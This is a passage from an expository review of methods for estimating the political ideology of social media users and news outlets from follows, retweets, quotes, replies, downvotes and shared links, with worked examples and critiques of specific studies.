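People also follow politicians they dislike, to keep an eye on them or to argue with them. Pew Research Center's *About one-in-five adult Twitter users in the U.S. follow Trump* measured how often users follow politicians across party lines, using a representative sample of 2,388 adult users who let researchers look at their accounts between December 2018 and July 2019. Trump was followed by 31% of Republicans and Republican leaners and 13% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. For Obama, the figures were 9% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats. Only 54% of Trump's followers approved of his job performance. Since 19% of all users followed Trump, these rates imply that very roughly four in ten of his followers were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

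In correspondence analysis, an account's score is the average score of its followers, divided by the singular value. If a president has 60% of his followers at +1 and 40% at −1, they average +0.2. If a little-known congressman from the same party has 95% of his followers at +1 and the rest at −1, they average +0.9. The president is therefore scored as nearly a centrist, which reflects how many opponents follow him rather than his policies. The error then spreads to users. A loyal Republican who follows the president gets a more moderate score than one who follows the congressman, and a Democrat who follows both out of curiosity is placed further right than her opinions justify.

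Barberá's original model handles this better, because its popularity term can account for a famous politician's followers on the other side. But that term raises the log-odds of a follow equally for everyone, so the model still predicts that, at any given level of political interest, the users furthest from a politician ideologically are the least likely to follow. If the angriest liberals are the most likely to follow Trump, following him will make their estimated ideology more moderate.

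One remedy is to leave presidents and celebrities off the list of accounts used to estimate ideology. Vendeville and colleagues used only members of parliament, who attract fewer casual followers than a head of state. But many people follow no political accounts except the famous ones. Pew Research Center found that 21% of users with public accounts followed any member of Congress, while 26% followed Obama. Removing the accounts with the most mixed audiences therefore reduces the number of users whose ideology can be estimated, and leaves those who remain with fewer follows each.

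### Scores that go out of date

Vendeville and colleagues preferred follows to retweets because follows are more stable. Retweets change with the news, and the study's data covered both Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the protests over French pension reform. But this stability also means that a list of follows partly reflects old interests, since users have little reason to unfollow a politician who has stopped posting.

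The elite accounts' scores also go out of date. Barberá and colleagues' reference set for correspondence analysis has 1,186 elite accounts with follow data from 2015, and later researchers have mostly kept using it. Shen, Bail and Volfovsky (2026), in *Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks*, tested how well such scores last. They started with 1,176 self-reported Democrats and Republicans who had taken part in a 2017 experiment on exposure to opposing views. In October and November 2022 they collected these people's follows again, along with up to 2,000 recent tweets from each account. They did the same for a new list of 933 elite accounts, including politicians, journalists, think-tank scholars and commentators.

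By then 335 of the participants had closed their accounts or made them private. Another 137, or 16% of the people whose data the researchers could still collect, didn't follow enough elite accounts to get a score. Of the remaining 704, 62% were Democrats, and the people who dropped out had been less active on Twitter from the start. The results therefore describe people who use Twitter a lot and stayed on it for five years.

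With the 2015 reference set, the scores did not match the stated party of 18% of the Democrats and 11% of the Republicans. Overall, about 85% were correct, compared with 95% for Barberá's campaign donors. Most of the mismatched people had described themselves as moderate or weak partisans, and their scores were near the centre, which means few of the errors were large.

Shen and colleagues infer from the difference between the parties that Democrats follow opponents more often. They may be right, but Wojcieszak and colleagues found almost no difference, with liberals choosing their own side for about 89% of their follows and conservatives for 88.5%. The gap could also come from where zero falls on the scale. On the same 2015 scale, Wojcieszak and colleagues counted scores from 0 to 1.2 as moderate and only higher scores as conservative. If the boundary between the parties is somewhat to the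 right of zero, a cut-off at zero will misclassify many moderate Democrats but few Republicans.

New reference data helped by moving several Democrats' scores from the right of zero to the left. A list from 2015 also lacks everyone who entered politics later, so a user who follows only newcomers gets no score. But some Democrats had strongly conservative scores with either list, presumably because they follow many people they disagree with.

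The scores of elite accounts also changed between the 2015 and 2022 data, with those of Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton moving about halfway to zero. Shen and colleagues suggest that their audiences had broadened to include more people from the centre and right, which would mean that the problem of mixed motives had grown over time. It is hard to believe that all three politicians had instead become half as liberal.

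Rescaling could explain part of the shift, because each analysis sets its own zero and unit. Here are three ways in which a famous Democrat could go from −1 to −0.5:

| | Famous Democrat | Obscure Democrat | Obscure Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in 2015 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2022, if the unit doubles in size | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2022, if zero moves half a unit to the left | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
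| 2022, if only the famous account's audience broadens | −0.5 | −1 | +1 |

The three politicians' scores fit all of these explanations. Rescaling certainly happens. When Shen and colleagues varied the set of elite accounts, the centre and spread of the participants' scores changed, but their order stayed much the same. A leftward shift of zero can't be the whole explanation, because it would have moved the misplaced Democrats further right, and several moved left. To isolate the drift, a researcher could fit a line that predicts new scores from old ones, using all the accounts that appear in both data sets, and then check whether the most famous accounts are furthest from the line. Without that step, we can't say how much of the halving is due to drift.

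The simplest remedy is to re-estimate the elite scores every few years. *Updated Twitter-based ideal points* (sdmccabe, 2021), published on GitHub, provides scores estimated from follows that an academic panel recorded between September 2020 and January 2021. The list includes members of two Congresses, governors, candidates, officials, pundits and news outlets. It also gives each legislator's identifier in the roll-call data, so other researchers can check how the scores order legislators within each party.

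### Adding the words people use

Shen and colleagues instead propose combining follows with text. They argue that a person's network can change for many reasons, while her language is a steadier guide to her views. Their model gives each user one position, which affects both which elite accounts she follows and which words she uses. It assumes that once this position is known, her follows carry no further information about her words.

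To estimate the positions, they make two tables with a row for each user. One has a column for each elite account, with a 1 if the user follows it, and the other has a column for each word, with a 1 if the user has ever tweeted it. From each table, they count what every pair of users has in common and divide by the square root of the product of the two users' totals, so that very active users don't dominate. They add the two similarities with equal weight, then calculate the eigenvectors of the combined table, which are sets of numbers, one per user, that summarise its main patterns. The first eigenvector mostly reflects how active users are. The second places similar users close together and dissimilar ones far apart, and they standardise it to get the ideology score. If they give the words no weight, the method is equivalent to correspondence analysis.

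In the earlier example with three invented users, follows alone put Ada at −1.22, Ben at 0 and Cleo at +1.22. Ben follows two of the same accounts as Ada and two of the same accounts as Cleo, and his similarity to each is 0.31. Suppose Ben and Cleo both tweet "border" and "taxes", while Ada tweets "justice" and "climate". The shared words raise Ben's similarity to Cleo by 0.50, to 0.81, while his similarity to Ada stays at 0.31. The new scores are −1.41 for Ada, +0.59 for Ben and +0.82 for Cleo.

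Ben is no longer in the middle, which is the improvement Shen and colleagues want. But Cleo's score has dropped by a third, although she still follows the same accounts and her words are no less conservative. It dropped because Ben's score moved to her side and the method standardised the scores again. A real politician's score can fall in the same way.

Correspondence analysis gave the 933 elite accounts scores in a rather narrow range. A text-only method, based on a model that represents words as lists of numbers, separated Democrats from Republicans somewhat better. The combined method separated them most clearly and placed independents around the centre. It also moved Hillary Clinton, the television host Tucker Carlson and CNN away from the moderate positions that correspondence analysis had given them.

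Wider separation does not prove greater accuracy, since a bare party label would separate the parties perfectly. Shen and colleagues checked the elite scores against party affiliation and, for news outlets, against published bias ratings, so the comparison mostly shows that the method can tell the sides apart. Whether Clinton belongs further left than correspondence analysis put her depends on how she compares with other Democrats. For members of Congress, correlating the scores with roll-call scores within each party would test that ordering much better.

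The words themselves are another reason for doubt, because they may partly separate pundits from officeholders, and the list of elites contains both. Among the words that most distinguished the 10% of elites with the most extreme scores were "FBI", "podcast", "GOP" and "Hunter". The more moderate half favoured "veterans", "infrastructure", "legislation" and "colleagues". Sitting legislators of any ideology use the second set of words in their work, while commentators have more reason to talk about scandals and podcasts.

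Shen and colleagues also ran a simulation, giving 100 artificial users known positions and generating up to ten sources of data from those positions. Each added source improved the ordering of the users, especially among the 25 at one extreme. This confirms that combining sources works when they all reflect the same ideology, but it does not test whether follows and words do.

In the combined scores, the average Republican participant moved from +1.36 in 2017 to +1.12 in 2022, while the average Democrat stayed at −0.92. Some Republicans may have moderated, as Shen and colleagues suggest. But the study estimated positions separately for each point in time, from the follows and tweets available then, so rescaling could also explain the shift, as it could for the politicians' scores.

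### After free access ended

Keeping scores up to date requires new follower lists. Barberá could download the complete list of followers for every account he chose, but such lists became hard to get in February 2023, when Twitter put its data interface behind an expensive paywall. Vendeville and colleagues collected their French follow data that month. In Britain, a general election has since replaced many of the MPs whom Gaughan scored.

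Researchers can still reuse old data. Vendeville and colleagues have released their scores for nearly a million French users, but they anonymised them, so nobody can look up a particular account or see whom it follows now. The 2021 scores on GitHub cover elite accounts but not the users in the panel. A researcher can still score someone on X today by applying old elite positions to the accounts that person follows now, if the person shares the list or the researcher pays for the data. The result will be out of date in the ways Shen and colleagues describe.

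The French study is also one of the most recent validations on X. Vendeville and colleagues compared the scores with political views stated in users' profiles, which the method had not used. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with follow data from after the paywall, when many users left the platform.

Many of them went to Bluesky, a Twitter-like network with open data. The follow method should be easy to run there, but researchers have mostly measured politics in other ways. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) scored people by the news sites they linked to, and classified 75% of active sharers as left-leaning and 7% as right-leaning. Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, scored the text of posts on Bluesky and on Truth Social, Donald Trump's network. They avoided follows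 because they wanted scores they could compare between the two networks, and follow data aren't consistently available across platforms.

A one-sided platform may also lack the left-right contrast that correspondence analysis found on Twitter. *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025) mapped 15,015 follow ties among 219 congressional Democrats on Bluesky and found that they clustered strongly into representatives and senators. The study doesn't cover ties between politicians and the public, but it shows that something other than ideology can become the main division when the other party is missing.

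Researchers could properly test scores based on Bluesky follows by comparing them with the labels in *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset that records users' stances on the main candidates in the 2024 presidential election and their network connections. Accuracy alone would not mean much, because Trump's opponents on Bluesky far outnumber his supporters. In one hand-labelled set of Bluesky users that Ameen and Healey cite, 87.6% opposed him and 8.8% supported him.

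## Retweets, replies and votes as evidence of agreement

A retweet passes one message on to a user's own followers, on a known date. It should therefore come closer to a statement of opinion than a follow, which may be years old and covers everything an account posts. Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), in *Political Polarization on Twitter*, collected 252,300 political tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 American midterm elections and built two networks from them. The first linked two users if either had retweeted the other, and the second linked them if either had mentioned the other by name, including in a reply. Only the retweet network split into a left-wing and a right-wing camp.

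Among users whose politics had been identified by hand, retweets between left and right were only 3% to 5% as common as they would have been if people had ignored politics. Mentions, which people used to argue with their opponents, were much less one-sided. Left-leaning users mentioned right-leaning ones 68% as often as expected by chance, and right-leaning users mentioned left-leaning ones 77% as often.

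Conover and colleagues think hashtags exposed left-leaning and right-leaning users to each other's tweets. Almost 30% of the tweets under #p2, a progressive hashtag, came from right-leaning users, so a progressive who searched for it would see posts she might reply to but wouldn't retweet. Users who mixed left-wing and right-wing hashtags sent and received more mentions across party lines. That fits the explanation, although people who enjoy arguments may both mix hashtags and mention their opponents.

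Twitter (where a retweet is now called a repost) offers several ways to react to a post, and some other sites add a vote:

| Act | What the user does | What it implies about agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Retweet | Repeats a post unchanged | Usually agreement |
| Quote | Repeats a post with a comment | Depends on the comment |
| Reply | Answers the author | Little by itself |
| Mention | Names an account in a post | Little by itself |
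| Vote | Marks a post up or down | Agreement or disagreement, depending on the direction |

Most studies rely on retweets. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026), for example, infers opinions from 50 days of retweets in 2017, on the assumption that people who retweet a message agree with it and care enough to pass it on.

### From a network to a label for each user

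Community detection methods look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Conover and colleagues used a simple one called label propagation. Every user starts with one of two labels, A or B, and then takes whichever label is most common among the users she is linked to. A user linked to five As and two Bs, for example, becomes an A. The computer repeats this until the labels stop changing.

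The outcome can depend on the starting labels, so these came from another method, which splits a network to maximise the number of links inside groups relative to the number expected by chance. Across a hundred runs of the procedure, the groupings agreed at 0.96 on average for retweets and 0.89 for mentions, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings.

This procedure uses no political information, so A and B could be fans of two football clubs. To identify the groups, two of the researchers read the tweets of 1,000 random users. One retweet group had 7,115 members, of whom 93.4% were on the right and 1.2% on the left. The other had 11,355 members, of whom 80.1% were on the left and 8.7% on the right. The researchers couldn't classify the rest. Excluding those users, the first group was about 99% right-wing and the second about 90% left-wing. In the mention network, one group contained 98%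 of the users and was 52% right-wing and 40% left-wing. The runs had agreed closely on that group too, so a stable group isn't necessarily political.

The retweet groups were impressively pure, but the sample consisted of people who used political hashtags, most of whom made their side obvious. The readers also judged users by the same six weeks of tweets that supplied the links. Because the researchers asked for two groups, moderates had to go into one of them.

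Labels can also spread outwards from accounts whose politics are known. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, did this for the French presidential election of 2017, with five parties instead of two sides. He imagined a process in which each user keeps copying the opinion of a random account she has retweeted, while official party accounts never change theirs. In the long run, the share of time that user i spends supporting party s is:

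xᵢ(s) = zᵢ(s) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(s)

Here zᵢ(s) is the share of user i's retweets that come from party s's own accounts, and wᵢⱼ is the share that come from another user j. Suppose 40% of a woman's retweets come from Socialist accounts, 10% from centrist ones and 50% from a friend whose Socialist share is 0.9 and centrist share is 0.1. The woman's Socialist share is 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.85, so the model labels her a Socialist.

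Copying from a friend was useful mainly because it covered the 27% of users who had never retweeted a party account. It added little for the other 73%, for whom direct retweets of party accounts identified the right party in 95.1% of cases and the full model in 96.2%. The model was right for 92.5% of all 15,607 users, which implies an accuracy of very roughly 80% for those who had never retweeted a party account.

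Vendeville also ran the model on follows and mentions. The last column below shows the accuracy after a second program used the users' true parties to draw the best boundaries between the groups.

| Network | Party with the largest share is correct | Correct with fitted boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Follows | 84.2% | 89.4% |
| Mentions | 64.4% | 83.9% |

Mentions contain a good deal of information about users' party support, but treating them as agreement leads a model to misclassify users. In the mention network, one such model correctly identified only 2% of the supporters of the far-right National Front, perhaps because so many of their mentions were attacks. Once the model had information about a typical supporter's pattern of mentions, it regained most of the lost accuracy.

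The comparison is imperfect because the three networks contain somewhat different users, and because party accounts reached fewer people through follows and mentions, which gave the model less information. The study also left out 3,401 accounts without a party label and 803 with more than one, so the accuracy applies only to people who openly supported one party.

### Retweets in the ideal-point model

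Researchers can place users along an axis instead of in a camp by applying Barberá's follow model to retweets. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (Rao, Wang and Lerman, 2025) does this for people who tweeted about abortion in 2022, the year the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The equation is the same, except that it gives the probability of a retweet instead of a follow.

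Rao and colleagues wanted to compare people's ideology with their views on abortion, so they took retweets from general political discussion instead of from the abortion tweets. They used 2,200 political elites with known leanings and kept only interactions that occurred at least ten times. The method scored 392,691 users, 78% of them liberal. Among 32,000 users who also had follow-based scores, the two scores had a correlation of 0.91, close to what *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* found with the same approach.

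So retweets and follows give similar ideology scores for people who do plenty of both. But the correlation covers liberals and conservatives together, and Rao and colleagues don't report how well the scores agree within either group. Their other check, a correlation of 0.86 between each state's average score and its Republican vote share in 2020, is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate for individuals.

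Recording only whether a user retweeted an account, and not how many times, probably reduces accuracy only slightly. When Vendeville ignored the counts, his accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.6%. When he also ignored who had retweeted whom, it fell to 74.9%.

Missing retweets are a more awkward problem. This model, like the follow model, treats not choosing an account as evidence of distance from it. But the Ohio user can retweet only what she sees. If a senator's posts never appear in her feed, the missing retweets reflect the feed and her habits more than her opinion of the senator. The interest term accounts for people who rarely retweet, but not for a feed that shows them mainly one side.

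### Quotes and the criticism they carry

Wojcieszak and colleagues studied whom a random sample of 1.5 million users followed, what they shared between 2016 and 2019, and how they commented on what they shared. The list of elites had 489 politicians, 2,016 pundits and 119 news organisations, including Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Fox News. Yet only 23% of users followed three or more of these accounts, while 53% followed at least three of 1,000 celebrities.

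The researchers could give a follow-based score to 180,203 people, who made up 13% of the sample but produced 86% of all shares of elite tweets. They then excluded moderates and compared 115,589 liberals with 35,474 conservatives. Sharing was slightly more one-sided than following. Of the 20.7 million elite tweets these users shared, 93% came from their own side, or roughly 13 for every one from the other. The ratio was 10 to 1 for liberals and 20 to 1 for conservatives, although the two groups were equally one-sided in whom they followed. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers included moderates.

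These shares include quotes, which contain much of the disagreement. Liberals added a comment to 37% of the tweets they shared from the other side and conservatives to 33%, compared with 8% and 6% for tweets from their own side. To judge the tone of the comments, the researchers trained a neural network on 8,351 hand-labelled quotes. It classed 63% of the quotes of opponents as negative. Only 5% of all shares were of opponents' tweets and had no negative comment.

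According to the published percentages, about 95% of plain retweets were of the user's own side, but only about 72% of quotes were. So a method that counts both as agreement will make more mistakes with quotes. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026), a study of the 2020 presidential election, counts them alike, scoring each retweet or quote of a politician −1, 0 or +1 according to the politician's side. If a liberal retweets eight Democrats and quotes two Republicans to mock them, the average is −0.6, when it would be −1 without the quotes.

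Reading the tone of the comment doesn't fully solve this. Going by the rounded percentages, about half of users' quotes of their own side were negative too. Because people share their own side so much more, about two thirds of all negative quotes were of allies. Some of these may be real disagreements within a party. Others may be angry comments about what the ally's tweet reported, which a program could easily mistake for criticism of the ally. Treating every negative quote as disagreement with the quoted user would introduce many new errors. Dropping quotes altogether seems safer and would lose less than a tenth of the shares.

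Plain retweets can also mislead. Wojcieszak and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that users share some posts to perform for their followers, and that people who believe their friends are very partisan may avoid sharing an opponent's post even when they like it. If they are right, retweet-based scores will make some users look more partisan than they are in private.

### Replies to posts people dislike

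Wojcieszak and colleagues did not study replies. The best recent evidence on replies comes from *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which measured personal values such as tradition and caring. These are related to ideology but different from it. In September and October 2024, American users of X filled in a survey about 19 values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds and their interactions with posts for the next 24 hours. A language model rated which values each post expressed.

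For each person, the researchers correlated how the 19 values ranked in importance in the survey with how they ranked in the posts the person had engaged with. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that the person tended to engage more with values they cared less about.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
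| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Reposts were the closest to people's own values, and replies had almost no relation to them. This agrees with the French and American findings on mentions, though the measure is quite different. But the sample is small, with 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, and about 65 of those acts (6.8%) were replies. The difference between Democrats and Republicans in the last row could easily be noise.

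According to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news report from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. This is a stronger claim than the paper makes, and the paper's figures for likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the engagement, suggest the opposite.

The study's main finding was that posts from the accounts people followed on X matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the "For You" algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated with people's own at −0.15 overall (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication found a similar gap between the parties, but with a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

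Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies could be responsible. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes might then see more of them and argue more. Their results are consistent with such a loop, but they didn't test it and call for an experiment.

If the loop exists, it could also bias ideology scores. A liberal whose feed fills up with conservative posts has more chances to reply to conservatives, so a larger share of her replies may go to them even if her views don't change. A score that treated replies as agreement would then move her to the right.

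### Votes against

Retweets and likes have no negative counterpart that researchers can see. Reddit users can vote posts down, but outsiders see only the totals. Menéame, a Spanish site where people post links to news stories and vote on the stories and comments, is a rare case where researchers can see individual negative votes. It also shows everyone the same main page, so a personalised algorithm can't explain why people vote differently.

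*Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (Candellone, Babul and colleagues, 2025) uses about 1.9 million votes on stories and 3.1 million on comments from December 2022 to August 2023. The site's guidelines reserve downvotes mainly for spam, but people use them to express disapproval. Only 3% of all votes were negative, but among the stories sorted by topic, the share was 8% for general politics and 17% for the war in Ukraine.

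They analysed the votes in two ways. They gave correspondence analysis the upvotes alone, and they gave both kinds of vote to a method called SHEEP, which treats an upvote as a spring that pulls two users together and a downvote as one that pushes them apart. On a single axis, SHEEP looks for the positions x that minimise

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

while keeping the overall spread of the positions fixed. Aᵢⱼ is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes between users i and j. If it is positive, a large distance between them raises E. If it is negative, a large distance lowers E.

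Suppose Eva and Finn have exchanged four upvotes, and Eva has also given Gus two downvotes. Based on the upvotes alone, Eva and Finn have the same position. Including the downvotes separates them, and the best positions become −1.00 for Eva, −0.55 for Finn and +1.55 for Gus. Gus is now the most extreme of the three, although he has never voted, because the calculation ignores who cast each downvote and who received it. In the real data, votes between users tended to be symmetrical, which reduces this problem. The full method calculates positions on several axes and then condenses them into one.

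Correspondence analysis and SHEEP put users in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.88 on Ukraine and 0.80 on general politics, and most of the disagreement was at the extremes. On Ukraine, both methods found a camp critical of NATO and a camp that supported it. Correspondence analysis mixed left-wing critics of NATO with people who consistently upvoted RT, the Russian state broadcaster. SHEEP put many of RT's supporters at the far end, and these users had cast mostly negative votes.

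It made the same distinction among news outlets, where correspondence analysis placed the independent left-wing sites *CTXT* and *Público* close to Russian-funded ones. The researchers checked the outlets' scores against a left-right scale based on which outlets Spanish parties mentioned in their tweets.

| | Ukraine stories | General politics |
|---|---|---|
| SHEEP with the left-right scale | 0.38 | 0.87 |
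| Correspondence analysis with the left-right scale | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| The two methods with each other | 0.58 | 0.76 |

On general politics, downvotes improved the outlets' scores. On Ukraine, neither method matched left and right well, since several left-leaning outlets strongly opposed Russia.

The difference came from the real downvotes rather than the choice of algorithm. When the researchers reran SHEEP with the real upvotes and an artificial negative tie between every pair of users who had no tie, the results resembled those of correspondence analysis.

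Users at SHEEP's extremes may not hold extreme opinions. Someone with ordinary left-wing views and a bad temper would also cast many downvotes and move towards the extremes. The upvotes for RT suggest that many of these users do have unusual views, but no survey confirms it. When Candellone and colleagues compared users' scores with the politics of the outlets they voted for, correspondence analysis tracked left and right more evenly than SHEEP did. They conclude that SHEEP picks up hostility as well as ideology. Upvotes may be enough to place ordinary users, and downvotes help to identify users who clash with others, at least on this site, where most users are on the left.

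Another weakness of correspondence analysis here was that it placed people who had cast only a few votes, all for extreme users, at the extremes, whereas SHEEP left them near the centre for lack of evidence. Few other sites publish both positive and negative judgements, but X does so through Community Notes, which lets users rate each other's corrections to posts.

### Letting a model weigh the ties

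A researcher can combine several kinds of tie and use a model to estimate how much weight each should get. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2016) did this in *Ideology Detection for Twitter Users with Heterogeneous Types of Links*, using follows, retweets and mentions of a selected set of politicians. To show why several kinds are needed, they compare two television presenters: Rachel Maddow, a liberal, and Megyn Kelly, then at Fox News. The two have similar follows but clearly different retweets.

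Their model, ML-IPM, resembles the roll-call model. On one axis, the log-odds that user i has a tie of type r to politician j are pᵢqⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ + bⱼ⁽ʳ⁾. The user's position p is the same for every type of tie. For each type, the politician has a separate b, which reflects popularity, and a separate q, which reflects the side the ties come from.

This is more flexible than assuming that every tie means agreement. For example, a Democrat might have a q of −2 for retweets and +0.5 for mentions, and a b of zero for both. A user at −1 would then have an 88% chance of retweeting the Democrat and a 38% chance of mentioning them. For a user at +1, the chances would be 12% and 62%. The model can therefore learn that most people who mention this politician are opponents, and use a mention as evidence that someone is conservative.

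ML-IPM also gives each type of tie a weight. It calculates the average error in predicting each type of tie from the positions, multiplies each error by its weight, and minimises the total. The weights must multiply to 1, so they can't all be set to zero. The weights that minimise the total are therefore inversely proportional to the errors. With average errors of 0.3 for retweets, 0.4 for follows and 0.6 for mentions, the weights would be 1.39, 1.04 and 0.69.

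The weight depends on how predictable a type of tie is, which isn't quite the same as how much it reveals about ideology. If everyone mentions the president and nobody mentions a junior congressman, mentions get more weight because popularity alone makes them easy to predict.

Gu and colleagues report that combining the three types of tie ranked and classified users better than any single type did, and helped most with people who had few ties of one type. The estimation uses no party labels, only the choice of politicians. Its accuracy figures come from the Twitter of a decade ago and are mainly of historical interest.

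TIMME, a neural network that Xiao, Song and colleagues published in 2020, added likes and replies and depended more heavily on labels. It was trained on politicians whose party was known, then applied to other users. Follows were the most useful tie for predicting ideology in TIMME, whereas Vendeville got better results from retweets. The best tie may well depend on the users and the method. Politicians are also unusual training examples, because they retweet colleagues out of duty and mention opponents as part of their job, so weights that suit them may not suit the Ohio user.

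More recent studies mostly use simpler designs. Rao and colleagues use retweets alone, and Vendeville tests each network separately. In 2026, Shen and colleagues combined follows with words and gave the two equal weight.

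## Scoring outlets by who shares them, and users by what they share

Follows, retweets and replies connect accounts with each other, while a link to a news story connects a user with an outlet, so researchers can use it to score both. They score a website whose editors declare no party allegiance by who posts its stories, and a user by which outlets they link to.

An audience score is the average partisanship of the people who share or view an outlet or a single story. Most researchers calculate it for a whole site, identified by its web domain, although stories on the same site can attract quite different sharers.

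Suppose a researcher knows the party of 8,000 Twitter users, 6,000 of them Democrats and 2,000 Republicans, and counts how many from each party have linked to each of three sites. The simplest score is the number of Republican sharers minus the number of Democratic ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1, if only Democrats share the site, to +1, if only Republicans do. But this platform has three Democrats for every Republican, so a site that appeals equally to both will look liberal. The remedy is to compare percentages instead of numbers:

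audience score = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the share of the platform's Republicans who linked to the site, and d is the share of its Democrats who did.

| Site | Democrats who shared it | Republicans who shared it | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal magazine | 600 (10%) | 20 (1%) | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| City newspaper | 300 (5%) | 100 (5%) | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Business site | 120 (2%) | 120 (6%) | 0.00 | +0.50 |

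The correction multiplies every site's ratio of Republican to Democratic sharers by the same number, in this case three, so it changes where zero falls but not the order of the sites. Researchers need it to judge whether the business site has a right-leaning audience, but not to rank outlets.

The correction doesn't account for differences in activity between the parties. If the platform's Democrats each link to more sites than its Republicans, d will exceed r for most sites, and most sites will look liberal. Dividing by each party's total number of links would fix that, but it would give more influence to the few people who post the most.

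### Whose politics to count

These scores require knowing the politics of a large number of sharers. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked at Facebook, used data on 10.1 million American users who stated a political position in their profiles. They scored each story by averaging the positions of the people who shared it between July 2014 and January 2015, then averaged the story scores for each site. Fox News scored +0.80 and the Huffington Post −0.65.

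They scored only hard news, such as politics and world affairs, and only stories shared by at least 20 people who had stated a political position. That left 226,000 stories, roughly a quarter of the hard news in their data. Their follow-up article, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), reports that 25% of active American adults on Facebook stated a recognisable position. The figure was 31% for men and 22% for women, and higher among people who logged in often. If most of an outlet's readers don't state their politics on their profiles, its score depends on the minority who do.

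Voter registration avoids this problem, because nobody has to volunteer a label. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) scored each domain by comparing the fractions of registered Republicans and registered Democrats on Twitter who had shared links to it, leaving out domains with fewer than 50 shares. They wanted to know whether Google favoured sites with partisan audiences, so they applied the scores to search results collected from the browsers of 187 participants. But because registration doesn't separate moderates from radicals, a magazine that only moderate Republicans share and one that only the most radical Republicans share would both score close to +1.

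Researchers who have no registration data can infer users' politics from their behaviour instead. Stanford News describes an example from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which labelled about 44,000 Twitter users by their retweets of the two main presidential candidates in 2016. Those labels can be wrong when a user's retweets don't reflect their politics.

*Sharing the News in a Polarized Congress* (2017), a Pew Research Center report by Messing, van Kessel and Hughes, scored outlets by which members of Congress linked to them. The researchers collected 447,684 Facebook posts by 581 members from January 2015 to July 2017, and found links to 106 national news outlets in 42,219 of them. They gave each link the DW-NOMINATE score of the member who posted it, and averaged these scores for each outlet. DW-NOMINATE scores are based on roll-call votes, so unlike party registration, they also distinguish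 among members of the same party. Breitbart's links, for example, came mostly from the more conservative Republicans.

Because this method counts every link, members who post a lot have more influence. Similar numbers of Democrats (228) and Republicans (201) linked to the *New York Times* over the period, but the Democrats did so 3,761 times and the Republicans only 693 times. The newspaper scored −0.28. If every Democrat were at −0.4 and every Republican at +0.5, counting links would give the *Times* a score of −0.26, close to the published one, while counting each member once would give +0.02. Counting links measures which side most posts of *Times* stories come from, whereas counting members measures how many people on each side are willing to post one at all.

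Counting links also makes the scores sensitive to changes in how often each party links to news. After Donald Trump took office, links to national news rose from 8% to 16% of congressional Democrats' posts, while the Republican figure barely changed. With the same round numbers as before, an outlet with 100 links from each party scores +0.05. If Democrats then post twice as many links to it, its score falls to −0.10, even if no legislator's opinion of it has changed.

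### What a score of zero means

Bakshy and colleagues' score reflects any difference in what the two sides share, including the choice of topics, so they warn that it "is not a measure of media slant".

For the same reason, a score of zero means an outlet has a balanced audience. A news agency with careful, neutral reports can score zero, but so can a site that publishes angry columns from both sides, each popular with its own readers. In the congressional data, CNN was close to balance, with 1,011 links from Democrats and 1,062 from Republicans. We can infer little about its reporting from this. Eady and colleagues point out that politicians may share stories that make their own work look good, so some members may have linked to CNN because it had interviewed them.

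What counts as balanced also depends on how researchers labelled the sharers.

| Version | Label for each sharer | An outlet scores zero if |
|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues | Position stated on a Facebook profile | Its sharers' positions average out to the middle |
| Robertson and colleagues | Party registration | Registered Republicans and Democrats share it at the same rate |
| Messing and colleagues | Roll-call score | Its sharers are, on average, slightly to the left of Congress |

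In the version in the last row, the average member scored 0.11 because Republicans outnumbered Democrats in both Congresses. An outlet that all members shared equally often would therefore also score 0.11, and a researcher who treats zero as balanced will describe some slightly left-leaning audiences as neutral.

An outlet's reputation can also determine its score, regardless of what it publishes. Suppose a conservative site and Reuters publish identical reports about an earthquake. A liberal sharing the news will probably link to Reuters, because her followers will see the site's name before they read the story. If most liberals do this, the conservative site will keep a score of, say, +0.8 no matter how many neutral reports it runs.

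Republicans in Congress linked to Breitbart nearly 700 times in two and a half years, and Democrats never did. Breitbart presumably published at least a few stories in that time that would have helped a Democrat make a point, but Democrats may have avoided linking to it because a link might have annoyed their supporters regardless of the story. A simpler explanation is that Democrats disliked everything it published, and shares alone can't show which explanation is right. A test would have to compare how often people share the same text under different outlets' names.

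### Estimating users and outlets together

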